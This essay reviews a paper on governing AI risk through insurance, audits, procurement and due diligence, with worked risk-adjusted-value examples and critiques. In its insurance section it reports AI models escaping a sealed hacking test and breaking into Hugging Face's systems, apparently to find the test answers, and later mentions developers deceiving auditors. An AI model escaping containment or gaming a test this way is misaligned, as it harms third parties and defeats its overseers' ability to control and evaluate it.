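# "AI Governance through Markets": insurance, audits, procurement and due diligence as ways to govern AI risk

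## The central argument: AI risk as a market failure

Market governance steers companies' behaviour through financial incentives, such as insurance prices, large customers' contract terms and investors' funding decisions. Under regulation, by contrast, a government sets rules and punishes whoever breaks them. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) argue that market governance should become a key approach to the risks of artificial intelligence, alongside regulation. They examine four mechanisms: insurance; auditing, in which an outside body checks a company's systems or practices against a stated standard; procurement, which covers buying by governments and companies and the conditions they set for suppliers; and due diligence, in which an investor examines a company before committing money.

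The paper came out in January 2025 and was revised in March. Its three authors all list MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, as an affiliation. Philip Moreira Tomei is also director of research at the AI Objectives Institute, and his MATS page, *Philip Moreira Tomei*, lists the "financialisation of risk" among his interests. Matija Franklin is also at the AI Objectives Institute and at University College London. Rupal Jain is at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, which is known for market-oriented economics.

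### The economic terms

The argument depends on some standard ideas from economics, and it is easier to follow with those in hand.

An externality is a cost or benefit, such as pollution, that falls on people outside a transaction and is not reflected in its price. Bornstein and Bedi (2026) estimate in *AI Cap-and-Trade* that OpenAI uses about 850,000 kilowatt-hours a day to answer queries, which produces roughly 350 tons of carbon dioxide at the average US emissions rate for electricity. Unless a government charges for those emissions, neither OpenAI nor the user pays for the damage from them.

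Information asymmetry means that one party to a deal knows more about the risks than the other. A company that buys insurance for its use of AI knows which models it runs and how carefully it supervises them, but the insurer mostly does not.

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care because someone else will bear the loss. A firm fully insured against lawsuits has less reason to spend money avoiding them.

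A firm is judgment-proof when it could not pay the full damages it might owe, so it has no financial reason to care about harm beyond its assets. A company worth $500 million loses the same amount whether a court orders it to pay $1 billion or $100 billion. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, treats this as a source of moral hazard in its own right. Bankruptcy caps the firm's loss much as an insurance policy would, except that the firm pays no premium and the victims go uncompensated for the rest.

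These all depart from a benchmark that Trout also sets out. If everyone is rational and fully informed, firms can pay what they owe and the courts work properly, then legal liability is enough to produce the efficient level of care. Firms keep adding precautions until the next dollar spent on safety prevents only a dollar of harm. Anyone arguing for market governance therefore has to identify which of these conditions fails for AI and show that the proposed mechanism repairs that failure.

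### The argument, premise by premise

Tomei and colleagues' argument can be put as follows.

Premise 1: Uncertainty about the risks of AI deters firms from adopting it.

The second premise is that this is a market failure. Firms do not measure the costs that AI may impose on them, and prices leave out the costs that AI imposes on others.

Premise 3: Insurance, auditing, procurement and due diligence can correct the failure, by distributing risk, discovering information, setting standards and directing capital.

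Premise 4: All four mechanisms need standardised disclosure, meaning that every AI company publishes the same defined facts in the same form.

Conclusion: Regulators and researchers should develop these mechanisms, and the disclosure they require, alongside conventional regulation.

The evidence for Premise 1 is mixed. BCCI, the Bulgarian chamber of commerce, has published 2025 figures on why firms in the European Union considered AI but did not use it. About 54 percent of these firms cited unclear legal consequences and 53 percent cited data protection and privacy, but 70 percent cited a lack of expertise. The group made up only about 11 percent of EU firms with ten or more staff. According to Euronews (2026), each of the two concerns was holding back fewer than 8 percent of all European businesses. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) reports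 a similar ranking from a study of euro area firms, with skills first and privacy, ethics and compatibility with existing systems behind. The share of EU firms using AI rose from 8.1 percent in 2023 to 20 percent in 2025, according to Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026). Uncertainty may have slowed that growth but did not stop it, and disclosure would not give firms the skilled staff they lack.

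The premise may hold up better in future than it has so far. American insurers have been asking state regulators for permission to exclude AI-related damage from ordinary business policies, and the regulators have approved more than 80 percent of the requests, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS. It argues that for many businesses, an activity nobody will insure is effectively forbidden. That is a forecast about coming policy renewals. Insurers wrote most existing policies before generative AI spread, and those policies probably still cover such damage. Still, the forecast is close to the mechanism Tomei and colleagues have in mind, in which insurers won't price a risk they cannot see and their customers hold back.

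Premise 2 conflates two problems that need different remedies. Suppose a hospital buys a diagnostic system without knowing how often it errs, and later has to compensate patients. The hospital failed to measure one of its own costs, and better information would solve that problem because the hospital has every reason to use it. Now suppose a developer releases a model that helps a stranger attack a city's water supply. The developer might know the exact probability of such an attack and still have no financial reason to act on it, because the city bears the cost. Better information would help the city only if someone could make the developer pay for the damage.

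### Risk-adjusted value

The same gap appears in the formula that Tomei and colleagues use to connect AI risk with investment decisions. They define the risk-adjusted value (RAV) of an AI investment as

RAV = E(X) − λ·σ(X)

Here X is the uncertain return on the investment, and E(X) is its expected value, the average of all possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. σ(X) is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the outcomes spread around that average. λ (lambda) is the investor's aversion to risk, or how much expected return the investor would give up to remove one unit of spread. An investor with λ = 0 cares only about the average.

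Suppose a project has an expected return of $100 million, a standard deviation of $40 million and λ = 0.5. Its RAV is 100 − 0.5 × 40, or $80 million, so the firm goes ahead. Suppose there is also a 1 percent chance, independent of the project's commercial performance, that the system causes $2,000 million of harm to outsiders. This lowers the RAV only if the firm has to pay for the harm.

If nobody can hold the firm liable, nothing happens. The harm is no part of X, and the RAV is still 80.

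If the firm must pay in full, the expected return drops by 1 percent of 2,000, to 80. A 1 percent chance of losing 2,000 has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 2,000² × 0.01 × 0.99, which is 39,600. Variances of independent risks add, so the total variance is 1,600 + 39,600 = 41,200, and the standard deviation rises from 40 to about 203. The RAV is now 80 − 101.5, or about −21, so the firm drops the project.

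If the firm is liable but has only $500 million to pay with, it can lose at most 500. The expected return is 95, the standard deviation about 64 and the RAV about 63, so the project goes ahead.

The last column of the table shows the gain in RAV from a safety measure that halves the chance of harm. The firm would pay at most this amount for the measure.

| What the firm pays if the harm occurs ($ million) | Expected return | Standard deviation | RAV | Worth of halving the risk |
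|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 40 | 80 | 0 |
| All 2,000 | 80 | 203 | −21 | 38 |
| At most 500 | 95 | 64 | 63 | 8 |

In every row, the safety measure reduces the expected harm to outsiders by $10 million. A firm with no liability would spend nothing on it, and the judgment-proof firm would spend less than the measure is worth to the people at risk.

Counting everyone's gains and losses, the project still has an expected surplus of $80 million, so the fact that full liability stops it does not show that full liability gives the right answer. The firm rejects the project because a single company cannot comfortably bear a 1 percent chance of a $2,000 million bill. An insurer with many unrelated risks could bear it for a premium not far above the expected loss of $20 million. At a premium of exactly $20 million, the firm's return would average $80 million with a standard deviation of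 $40 million, for an RAV of $60 million, and the project would go ahead with the victims' compensation secured. The paper's argument therefore depends on combining liability, without which the firm would have nothing to insure, with insurance, which makes the liability bearable.

### Risk to the firm and harm to others

The example raises an objection to RAV, which measures risk to the firm. Harm to other people enters the formula only if someone makes the firm pay for it, and an investor cannot tell from the formula whether anyone will. Tomei and colleagues concede that E(X) leaves out externalities unless someone adds them, and that σ(X) can also omit liabilities. They respond mostly by proposing disclosure, which helps investors estimate E(X) and σ(X) but does not move a cost from the public to the company.

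Disclosure alone could make matters worse for outsiders. Suppose that better information about the project in the example halves its commercial uncertainty, from 40 to 20. If the firm has no liability, its RAV rises from 80 to 90. The project looks more attractive and more firms take up similar ones, but the 1 percent chance of disaster is unchanged. Some hesitation about AI may therefore protect people who are not party to the decision, even though it is a cost under Premise 1 and often is one for the firm.

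The distortion is greatest for the rarest and largest disasters. If the expected harm stays at $20 million but comes from a 1 in 10,000 chance of $200 billion in harm, instead of a 1 in 100 chance of $2 billion, the firm with $500 million in assets has an RAV of 79.8, almost the same as it would have with no liability. A right to sue therefore gives a company of that size almost no additional incentive to reduce catastrophic risks from AI.

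Markets discourage some harms without help from the courts. If a product injures the people who buy it, sales fall and the loss shows up in E(X). Trout therefore argues that insurance adds less for product accidents and small risks than for catastrophes, where market pressure is weakest. Courts also already make AI companies pay: CSIS notes that Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement and is paying it from its own balance sheet. So the example's no-liability case is too bleak a description of the industry. The limited-liability case seems closer to the truth, at least for harms that exceed what a developer owns.

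In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Freedman argue that the government has to add the missing cost. Hadfield is a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, and Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI systems. They are not responding to Tomei and colleagues, but their argument applies directly. They argue that insurers cannot price AI risk until the law settles who is responsible when a system causes harm, and that without such rules the findings of private overseers have no consequences.

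Governments could also tax AI. Bornstein and Bedi describe several possible Pigouvian taxes, which are taxes on transactions that create a negative externality. One existing proposal would charge data centres 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $44,000 a day on their estimate of OpenAI's consumption. They object that a flat charge would penalise data centres that run on clean power. A bigger difficulty for governing AI risk is measurement. Electricity is metered, so a government can tax it without much argument over the quantity. To tax the risk of an AI disaster, it would need an estimate of the probability, which nobody yet knows how to make well. Liability avoids this problem because it applies only after the harm has happened, but it works only if the firm can still pay.

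Standard deviation is also a flawed measure of risk because it counts unexpected gains as well as losses. If the original project, free of liability, had a 1 percent chance of an extra $2,000 million in profit, its expected return would rise to 120, but its standard deviation would rise to 203 and its RAV would fall from 80 to about 19. A firm using this measure would therefore reject the chance of extra profit, even though it could lose nothing by accepting it.

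Standard deviation also describes rare disasters poorly. A 1 percent chance of losing 2,000 has the same standard deviation, about 199, as a coin toss that raises or lowers profit by 199, but only the first could ruin a firm worth 500. Past results also give little warning. If the 1 percent chance applied to each year separately, a firm would have about a 60 percent chance of avoiding the disaster for fifty years, and σ(X) calculated from its accounts would then still be 40. Measures based only on losses, such as the average result in the worst 1 percent of cases, avoid the lottery-ticket problem, but they are no better at capturing a loss that falls on someone else.

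### Reception

Few published works respond to the paper, and those that do mention it only briefly. Most of the criticism relevant to its argument is about the mechanisms it relies on, especially insurance, and was not written in response to the paper.

Bornstein and Bedi are the most sympathetic to the paper. They cite it as another call for market-based approaches, then apply the idea to a different problem, the amount of computing power that AI consumes. They propose a cap-and-trade system, in which an authority limits total consumption and gives each company an allowance, and efficient companies sell what they do not need to wasteful ones. Trading lets companies stay under the cap as cheaply as possible, but the authority has to impose the cap first. By requiring a cap, they go further than Tomei and colleagues towards dealing with the externality itself, although for a harm that is much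 easier to measure.

Trout lists the paper in a footnote among several market-based proposals, including Hadfield and Jack Clark's regulatory markets, in which governments license private regulators. In the next footnote, Trout writes that the alternatives to insurance "seem to be trying to reinvent the wheel", since insurance is a mature industry with experienced firms and well-understood regulation. Trout does not support this remark with a detailed comparison, and works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI, though the company did not fund the research. The remark also does not fit Tomei and colleagues well, because insurance is one of their own four mechanisms. Trout does not expect insurers to take on the most serious risks of frontier AI unprompted, and concludes that governments would probably have to require the cover.

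## Insurance as a way to price and reduce AI risk

An insurer that covers a company's liability pays for the harm the company does, so it gains if the company becomes more careful. Suppose a developer wants cover for damage its AI agents might do to outsiders. The insurer assesses what the agents can do, where customers run them and how the developer tests them. It then estimates how often and how much it would have to pay, and bases the premium on that estimate. If the developer's precautions lower the estimate, the developer pays less. The insurer can also refuse to sell the policy until the developer adopts particular safeguards. Trout suggests protections against prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document or web page hijack an AI system.

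After the policy starts, the insurer can inspect the developer or test its systems again, and raise the price at renewal if the results are bad. It can exclude kinds of loss that it cannot assess or afford, which leaves the developer to pay for them. After an accident, it can refuse the claim if the developer broke the policy's terms, for example by switching off a safeguard it had promised to maintain.

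Whether insurance reduces harm depends on what the insurer can observe. The firm in the earlier example, with $500 million in assets and a 1 percent chance of causing $2,000 million of harm, would pay at most $8 million for a safety measure that halves the chance if it were uninsured. With full cover, it pays a premium equal to the expected harm of $20 million. If the insurer notices the safety measure and cuts the premium to $10 million, the measure is worth $10 million to the firm, which is the expected harm it prevents. If the insurer can't tell whether the firm has taken the measure, the premium stays at $20 million and the firm gains nothing from the measure, so insurance has made it less careful than it was without cover. Much of the dispute over AI insurance is about which outcome is more likely.

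### New roofs and cyber policies

Tomei and colleagues present a case study of commercial property as proof that premiums reduce risk. As insurers raised premiums in areas prone to natural disasters, owners installed new roofs, updated their buildings' valuations and accepted higher deductibles (the part of a loss that the policyholder pays first) in return for better rates. Of these changes, only the new roofs clearly reduced risk. Updating a valuation changes what the insurer owes after a storm but does not affect the damage. A higher deductible mostly shifts the loss back to the owner, though an owner with more at stake may also take more care. The paper does not estimate how much damage the new roofs prevented.

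Property is also among the easiest risks to insure. Insurers have long records of what storms and fires cost, they know that a sound roof reduces damage, and an inspector can check whether a building has one. Even without insurance, owners have some reason to fix the roof because they bear the loss if their building is damaged. For a developer whose model might help someone attack a water system, insurers have no long record of such attacks and no agreed safeguard comparable to a sound roof, and the loss would fall on strangers rather than the developer.

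Even past AI losses are hard to average because they vary so widely. According to CSIS, they range from the 812 Canadian dollars that a chatbot cost Air Canada to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. In 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, assessed generative AI against nine standard criteria for an insurable risk. It found that generative AI clearly met only one and failed three, including the requirement that the largest possible loss be limited.

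Cyber insurance, the paper's other precedent, is a closer match. Tomei and colleagues describe it as at an early stage but already useful, because insurers charge companies with weak security more or refuse to cover them. They also concede that insuring AI will be difficult. Insurers can't easily see why an AI system behaves as it does. Many companies build on the same few models, so one fault could cause losses across whole industries at once. The law on liability, privacy and intellectual property is unsettled, which makes it hard to predict what a court would award.

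"AI Governance through Markets" suggests catastrophe bonds for losses too large for insurers. An insurer sells such a bond to investors, pays them interest, and keeps some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. The bonds bring in capital from outside the insurance industry and can pay out quickly. Many pay out on a measurable trigger, such as wind speed, rather than on the insurer's actual losses. The payout can therefore differ from the losses, a problem known as basis risk, and Tomei and colleagues cite the CrowdStrike software failure of 2024 as an example. A trigger for an AI disaster would probably be harder to define than one for a hurricane. The bonds alone would also do little to make developers careful, since investors do not normally inspect safety practices. They would mainly help insurers offer larger policies.

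### The objection from cyber insurance

The most developed case against relying on insurers also rests on the record of cyber insurance, the precedent that Tomei and colleagues examine. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) conclude that cyber insurers did little to reduce their customers' exposure to attacks.

On their account, cyber insurers struggled from the start to estimate risk because they had little data. The law required companies to report breaches of personal data but not most other attacks, which companies kept quiet to protect their reputations. The data insurers did have went out of date as attackers changed tactics. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 took insurers by surprise, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

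Insurers mostly relied on long questionnaires to assess each customer. A company could truthfully answer that it used encryption even if it had set it up badly. Insurers that wanted a closer look risked losing the customer to a competitor that asked fewer questions. Because insurers couldn't measure a company's security, they based most premiums on its revenue or industry. A company that spent money on better defences therefore often paid no less for insurance, as in the example's bad outcome, where the premium stays at $20 million whatever the firm does.

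Insurers also lacked good evidence about which safeguards to require, and Schwarcz and Wolff attribute this partly to the lawyers that insurers supplied. After an attack, these lawyers sometimes did not want anyone to record which defences had been in place, in case the record helped someone sue. Avoiding a record can reduce what the insurer pays out, but it also prevents the insurer and everyone else from learning how the attack succeeded. This seems the most troubling part of the objection, because better data would not fix it. If hiring a lawyer costs less than preventing an accident, an insurer can reduce its own losses while other people's losses stay the same.

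Insurers also have to account for correlated losses. An attack on Windows or Amazon's cloud service could hit thousands of policyholders at once, so insurers have limited their cyber cover and kept deductibles high. AI could create the same problem because AI companies' customers depend on a similarly small number of models.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect most of these problems to be at least as bad for AI. Victims of malware may never learn that an AI system wrote it, and there is less agreement about how to make AI safe than about how to secure a network. They make an exception for self-driving cars, whose crashes are public and may be frequent enough for insurers to build reliable models. So their objection is strongest for the general-purpose systems and rare disasters that most concern people who work on AI safety.

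### When insurance reduces harm

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replied to Schwarcz and Wolff. Trout works for an AI insurer, so has a professional stake in the debate, but concedes much of their case. They disagree mainly about whether cyber insurance's failures are permanent and whether insurers need accurate prices to do any good.

Insurance has what Trout calls a net regulatory effect when it reduces harm overall, even after counting the carelessness that comes from being insured (moral hazard). This can happen only if companies were taking too little care to begin with and the insurer can control moral hazard.

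Trout thinks frontier AI developers easily meet the first condition. They are racing for market share, and a company that pays for safety research shares the benefits with its rivals. A serious accident at one developer could turn the public against all of them, yet each would prefer that the others pay to prevent it. Young companies also tend to neglect rare disasters. Trout puts less weight on the judgment-proof problem for the largest developers. A company's combined policies seem to be limited to about $20 billion, so insurance would not add much to what a company the size of Google could already pay.

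On the second condition, Trout argues that cyber insurers have improved. Some now scan customers' systems continuously instead of sending an annual questionnaire, and they broadly agree on requiring certain controls, such as multi-factor authentication. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits insurers' worries with making that control standard. AI has an advantage here over some earlier technologies, because an insurer can attack a live AI system quite cheaply to see how it fails, which nobody can do with a nuclear reactor.

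Trout also points out that cyber insurance is profitable. In 2017, the year of the large WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, American cyber insurers paid out only about 32 percent of what they collected in premiums. They charged enough in total, but that doesn't show that attacks became rarer or that careful companies paid less. Trout accepts that the figures are little evidence of how well insurers price individual customers. The profits also come partly from excluding the worst scenarios from coverage.

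Even crude premiums also restrain activity. If the price depends only on a company's size and the scale of its deployments, being careful doesn't lower the premium, but each additional deployment raises it, so the company deploys less. The size of this effect depends on the company's attitude to risk. In the running example, the full premium cuts the uninsured firm's expected return from $95 million to $80 million, which is a substantial deterrent if the firm cares only about averages, as Trout assumes firms typically do. With the risk aversion of the earlier example (λ = 0.5), the risk-adjusted value falls only from 63 to 60, because the policy also removes the firm's risk of ruin. Crude pricing might therefore slow a bold developer considerably but a cautious one hardly at all. This is still useful, since bold developers are the bigger worry, but it is a much weaker result than making each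 deployment safer.

### The nuclear precedent

Trout cites nuclear power as evidence that insurers can price rare disasters. A 1981 study found that insurers' premiums implied about one serious accident in every 400 years of reactor operation. A 1975 report commissioned by the American government, then the most recent, had estimated one in every 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers' estimate was closer to the truth.

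A premium also has to cover expenses, profit and a margin for the unknown, so the high implied rate may reflect the insurers' nervousness as much as their knowledge. Even so, being nervous served them better than relying on the official calculation would have. Insurers have also missed other disasters entirely. They included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge until the attacks of September 11, 2001, which cost them $32.5 billion. Trout's explanation is that insurers do reasonably well with dangers they have thought about, even when the data are poor, but badly with dangers that have not occurred to them. An explicit duty to cover AI catastrophes would at least make insurers consider that risk.

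Nuclear insurers also had a lot of help from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which settled who was liable for an accident, required operators to carry insurance and put government money behind the private cover. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that provides the liability cover, has a monopoly, employs nuclear engineers and adjusts its premiums after inspecting each plant. Even so, its maximum cover has not grown substantially since 1957, after adjusting for inflation. CSIS adds that the United States has only about a hundred commercial reactors, all at known sites under one regulator, whereas thousands of unrelated businesses may be running the same AI model. This is a serious problem for insuring all those businesses, but it matters less for insuring the developers, who are even fewer than the reactors.

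### A mutual or a mandate

Trout therefore wants AI developers to have an insurer, preferably a mutual, which is a nonprofit insurer that its policyholders own. The developers would pay premiums based on their risk and activity, and together they would fund safety research and hold one another to common standards.

If developers won't do this voluntarily, Trout proposes a narrow mandate. Only the few frontier developers would have to buy cover, and only for specified catastrophes. The cover would have to be at least $2 billion and could not exclude risks such as biological attacks or failures of critical infrastructure. Developers could not use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because a captive has little independence and no reason to solve problems the whole industry shares. Trout expects a broad mandate with limits of about $100 million to achieve little, because insurers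 would spread their effort over many small policies and exclude the worst risks wherever they could.

Insurers told Trout that they might cover a few hundred million dollars for an annual premium of 6 to 10 percent of the limit, and Trout expects the ordinary market to fail much beyond $500 million. The government could then threaten to make insurers provide the cover jointly. If five developers instead formed a mutual insurer and each paid an annual premium of 10 percent of a $2 billion limit, it would collect $1 billion a year, but one full claim in the first year would cost $2 billion. Trout concedes that pooling works poorly for such rare and enormous losses. The hope is that an insurer with that much to lose would work hard to prevent them.

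That hope depends on which liability rule applies. Under a negligence rule, a company is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care, and courts often judge this by comparing the company with the rest of its industry. An insurer that covers the entire industry could then reduce its payouts by keeping everyone's standards low. Trout therefore favours strict liability for these catastrophes, which makes a developer pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. This would also reduce the role of the lawyers in Schwarcz and Wolff's account.

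Weil and Arnold (2025), in their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that insurance probably won't work without liability, even if the law requires companies to buy it. Insurers wouldn't expect to pay for the harm, so premiums would no longer reflect the risk. Gaps in the law, weak enforcement or legal immunity for developers could all have this effect.

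Liability still leaves the judgment-proof problem, in which a developer can't pay the damages it owes. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* (2024), Weil considers an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy. Weil proposes punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victims. Courts could award them after smaller accidents, so that a developer pays for having risked a larger disaster while it still has the money.

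### Insurance for companies that use AI

So far, American insurers have mostly responded to AI risk by excluding it from cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, a part of the data company Verisk that drafts standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover from a company's general liability policy for injury, property damage and offences such as defamation "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines broadly enough to include systems that produce text, images, audio, video or code (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Of two narrower versions, one excludes only advertising and personal injury, such as defamation, and the other excludes bodily injury and property damage under product policies (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*).

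The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed excluding claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS points out that a business could then lose its cover merely because the person suing mentioned AI.

The Information, a technology news site, first reported that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of exclusion requests. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* (2026) repeats the figure and adds that Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most. Approval lets an insurer use an exclusion but doesn't require it to, so the figure doesn't measure how many exclusions are in use. AIG has said it has no current plans to use the one it filed.

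CSIS calls AI exclusions in insurance policies "regulating by withdrawal". An exclusion treats careful and careless hospitals alike, so it gives neither a reason to improve. But it also hands the risk back to the company that uses the AI. A large company that has to pay for its own mistakes may well become more careful, since removing the cover also removes the moral hazard. Exclusions do more harm to small businesses that can't absorb a lawsuit, and to victims whom those businesses can't compensate.

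These businesses' AI suppliers often won't pay either. OpenAI's standard terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and other developers offer similar terms. The main exception is that several developers protect their customers against copyright and other intellectual property claims.

Specialist insurers are filling part of the gap, and a few assess AI systems and set conditions much as Tomei and colleagues would hope. Munich Re agrees on a target accuracy for a particular AI system and pays if the system falls short. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Trout's employer, requires customers to meet a safety standard for AI agents, and outside testers check compliance every quarter. These policies are small, with limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, whom CSIS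 quotes, think that fears about insurability will prove exaggerated and that a full market will develop as it did for cyber risk. They could easily be right about ordinary business uses.

### Insurance for companies that build it

AI developers are harder to insure. OpenAI had reportedly secured cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks by October 2025, a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in a single copyright settlement. A broker at Aon, the firm that arranged the policy, said insurers did not yet have enough capacity to cover AI developers. Both companies have reportedly considered captive insurers, which would set money aside for losses but would not subject them to checks by an outside insurer.

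In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped a sealed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. Trout had used a very similar accident, in which a model escapes during testing and commits cybercrimes, as an example of a catastrophe that market pressure does little to prevent. The damage was slight, but Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI to rely on. It asked for $100 million worth of computing power for community defences, and OpenAI had not agreed by the time CSIS wrote about the incident. Verisk was already drafting insurance exclusions for AI agents.

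CSIS makes four proposals. The federal government would set up a database of AI incidents to give insurers data on losses. State and federal officials would review the wording of exclusions before it becomes standard. Governments would license independent organisations to verify AI systems, an idea that came from Fathom, which paid for the CSIS report. Congress would prepare a federal backstop for catastrophes, for use only if private insurance proves inadequate.

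The first three would mostly help insurers judge the companies that use AI. The backstop comes closer to addressing the developers' problem. CSIS favours layered cover, as in nuclear power. It cites an industry proposal in which private insurance would cover about the first $500 million, an industry-funded pool in the low tens of billions would come next, and the government would pay only for losses above that. Making the industry pay first is meant to limit moral hazard. But even the $500 million layer is larger than the policy OpenAI reportedly bought.

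## Outside audits and purchasing rules

Insurers, investors and large customers all need to know how an AI developer behaves, but few of them can find out for themselves. An audit lets one specialist investigate for all of them. In a financial audit, an accountant checks a company's books against accounting rules. Shareholders and lenders rely on the result, although the company pays the accountant.

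An AI auditor might test whether a model can write working attack code, check that customers use the version tested, read the records of the decision to release the model and interview the staff who made that decision. The auditor then judges the findings against a standard, which could be a law, an industry norm or the developer's own safety policy. The choice of standard matters because a developer audited against its own vague policy can comply fully and get a clean report.

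Tomei and colleagues argue that audits ease a conflict between openness and secrecy. If a developer published everything about its systems, it would help rivals and thieves, but if it published nothing, the public would have to trust its claims. An auditor can examine the confidential evidence and publish only a conclusion. The paper also cites a catalogue of 43 questionable practices that researchers use to make AI systems look better than they are without quite committing fraud. An auditor who reran the tests could catch many of these practices, which readers can't detect from the published scores alone.

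The argument seems right but incomplete, because outsiders who can't see the evidence now have to trust the auditor, whom the developer usually picks and pays.

### What changed Zoom's behaviour

Tomei and colleagues use Zoom, the video-calling company, as their case study and take it as proof that audits work. By their account, Zoom came under scrutiny as its use surged during the pandemic, hired the security firms Trail of Bits and NCC Group to examine its software, and then made large improvements. These included "universal end-to-end encryption", which allows only the people on a call to decrypt it.

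The order of events suggests that press exposure was the cause. On March 31, 2020, the news site The Intercept reported that Zoom's calls lacked the end-to-end encryption it advertised, because Zoom held the encryption keys. The next day Zoom's chief executive, Eric Yuan, apologised for the company's security failings, stopped work on new features for 90 days and promised a review by outside experts. Within the week, New York City's education department told schools to stop using Zoom. The auditors may well have found faults that reporters would have missed, but Zoom brought them in after the exposure.

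In October 2020 Zoom launched real end-to-end encryption, which users had to switch on. In November the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, announced a settlement over its allegation that Zoom had misled users about encryption since at least 2016. The settlement came too late to have prompted the new encryption, though the investigation behind it may have added pressure. Its main contribution was to make outside checks last, since Zoom could otherwise have stopped hiring auditors once press coverage faded. Zoom had to get an outside assessment of its security every two years for two decades, from an assessor the FTC could reject.

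New York's decision was a market response, so the case gives some support to the paper's wider argument. But the audits mostly helped fix the problem after the false claim was exposed. If the FTC's dates are right, customers had by then relied on that claim for about four years.

### What a serious AI audit would involve

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan. Some of its more than forty authors work for organisations that already test AI models and would gain from more demand. The paper recommends that auditors cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. It also recommends that they examine the whole company, because a model can do damage before its release. For example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, which an audit limited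 to released products would not have covered.

The plan sets out four levels of assurance, with very rough costs.

| Level | Length and cost | What auditors could catch | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
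| 2 | Several months; $1 million or more | Negligence; selective reporting of test results | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Tampering with the monitoring equipment itself |
| 4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small secret training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

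Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 for every frontier developer and Level 2 soon for the leading ones, but they think the higher levels are not yet feasible. This is a serious limitation, because the audits available today assume that the developer isn't actively deceiving the auditor, and the people who most need reassurance are those who distrust AI companies.

The largest developers probably have more to fear from an audit's findings than from its cost. The findings could delay a release while competitors go ahead. Cost is unlikely to stop these developers, since even the upper levels of audit would cost very little next to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

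Auditors also need access that developers rarely give, which could include versions of a model without its safeguards, records of the company's computing use, minutes of meetings and interviews with staff. Companies already share such secrets during mergers, using isolated computer systems and small teams under strict confidentiality agreements. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software that protects both sides' secrets during a test, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count a refusal of access against the developer unless there is a good reason for it.

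Independence is harder to arrange. The lead auditor should own no shares in the company, and the fee should not depend on the verdict, but the auditor will still want to be hired again next year. Other professions treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides more than 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees. A specialist firm that divided its work equally among six frontier developers would get about 17 percent of its fees from each, which is over both limits. Brundage and colleagues suggest a higher threshold might be necessary, and want progress by the end of 2026 towards ways of paying auditors that don't depend on the companies they examine. They also propose a body to inspect the auditors and withdraw their credentials, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States set up after the Enron accounting scandal.

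A good audit can also go out of date within days, because developers keep changing their systems. The plan therefore calls for certificates that lapse when the assumptions behind them stop being true.

Brundage and colleagues doubt that customers will create enough demand for outside audits. Some frontier developers have little interest in selling to businesses, and Safe Superintelligence, a research company, does not prioritise selling anything yet. Others may see a short-term advantage in cutting corners, and companies that expect to lose money for years may not respond much to market pressure. Brundage and colleagues see a legal mandate as a safeguard in case market pressure is too weak, but warn that it could burden developers without making anyone safer.

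### Licensed verifiers

Hadfield and Freedman would back the private checks with public authority. Officials often lack the technical knowledge to write workable rules for AI, while companies have that knowledge but no mandate to decide which risks everyone else should accept. Industries have governed themselves well when the problem was mainly coordination. American railways, for example, agreed on time zones and track gauges. In finance, a private body regulates thousands of brokers, but a government agency oversees it.

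Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, illustrate the difference with steam boilers. Nobody wanted boilers to explode on riverboats, so engineers could write a safety standard in 1836 without much public debate. People disagree far more about what counts as discrimination by an algorithm. The International Organization for Standardization has nevertheless published a technical report on bias in AI, and most of the experts on its committees work for companies that will use its standards. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 to read its fourteen AI standards. (Clark works for Anthropic, so this is not simply an outsider's complaint about industry.)

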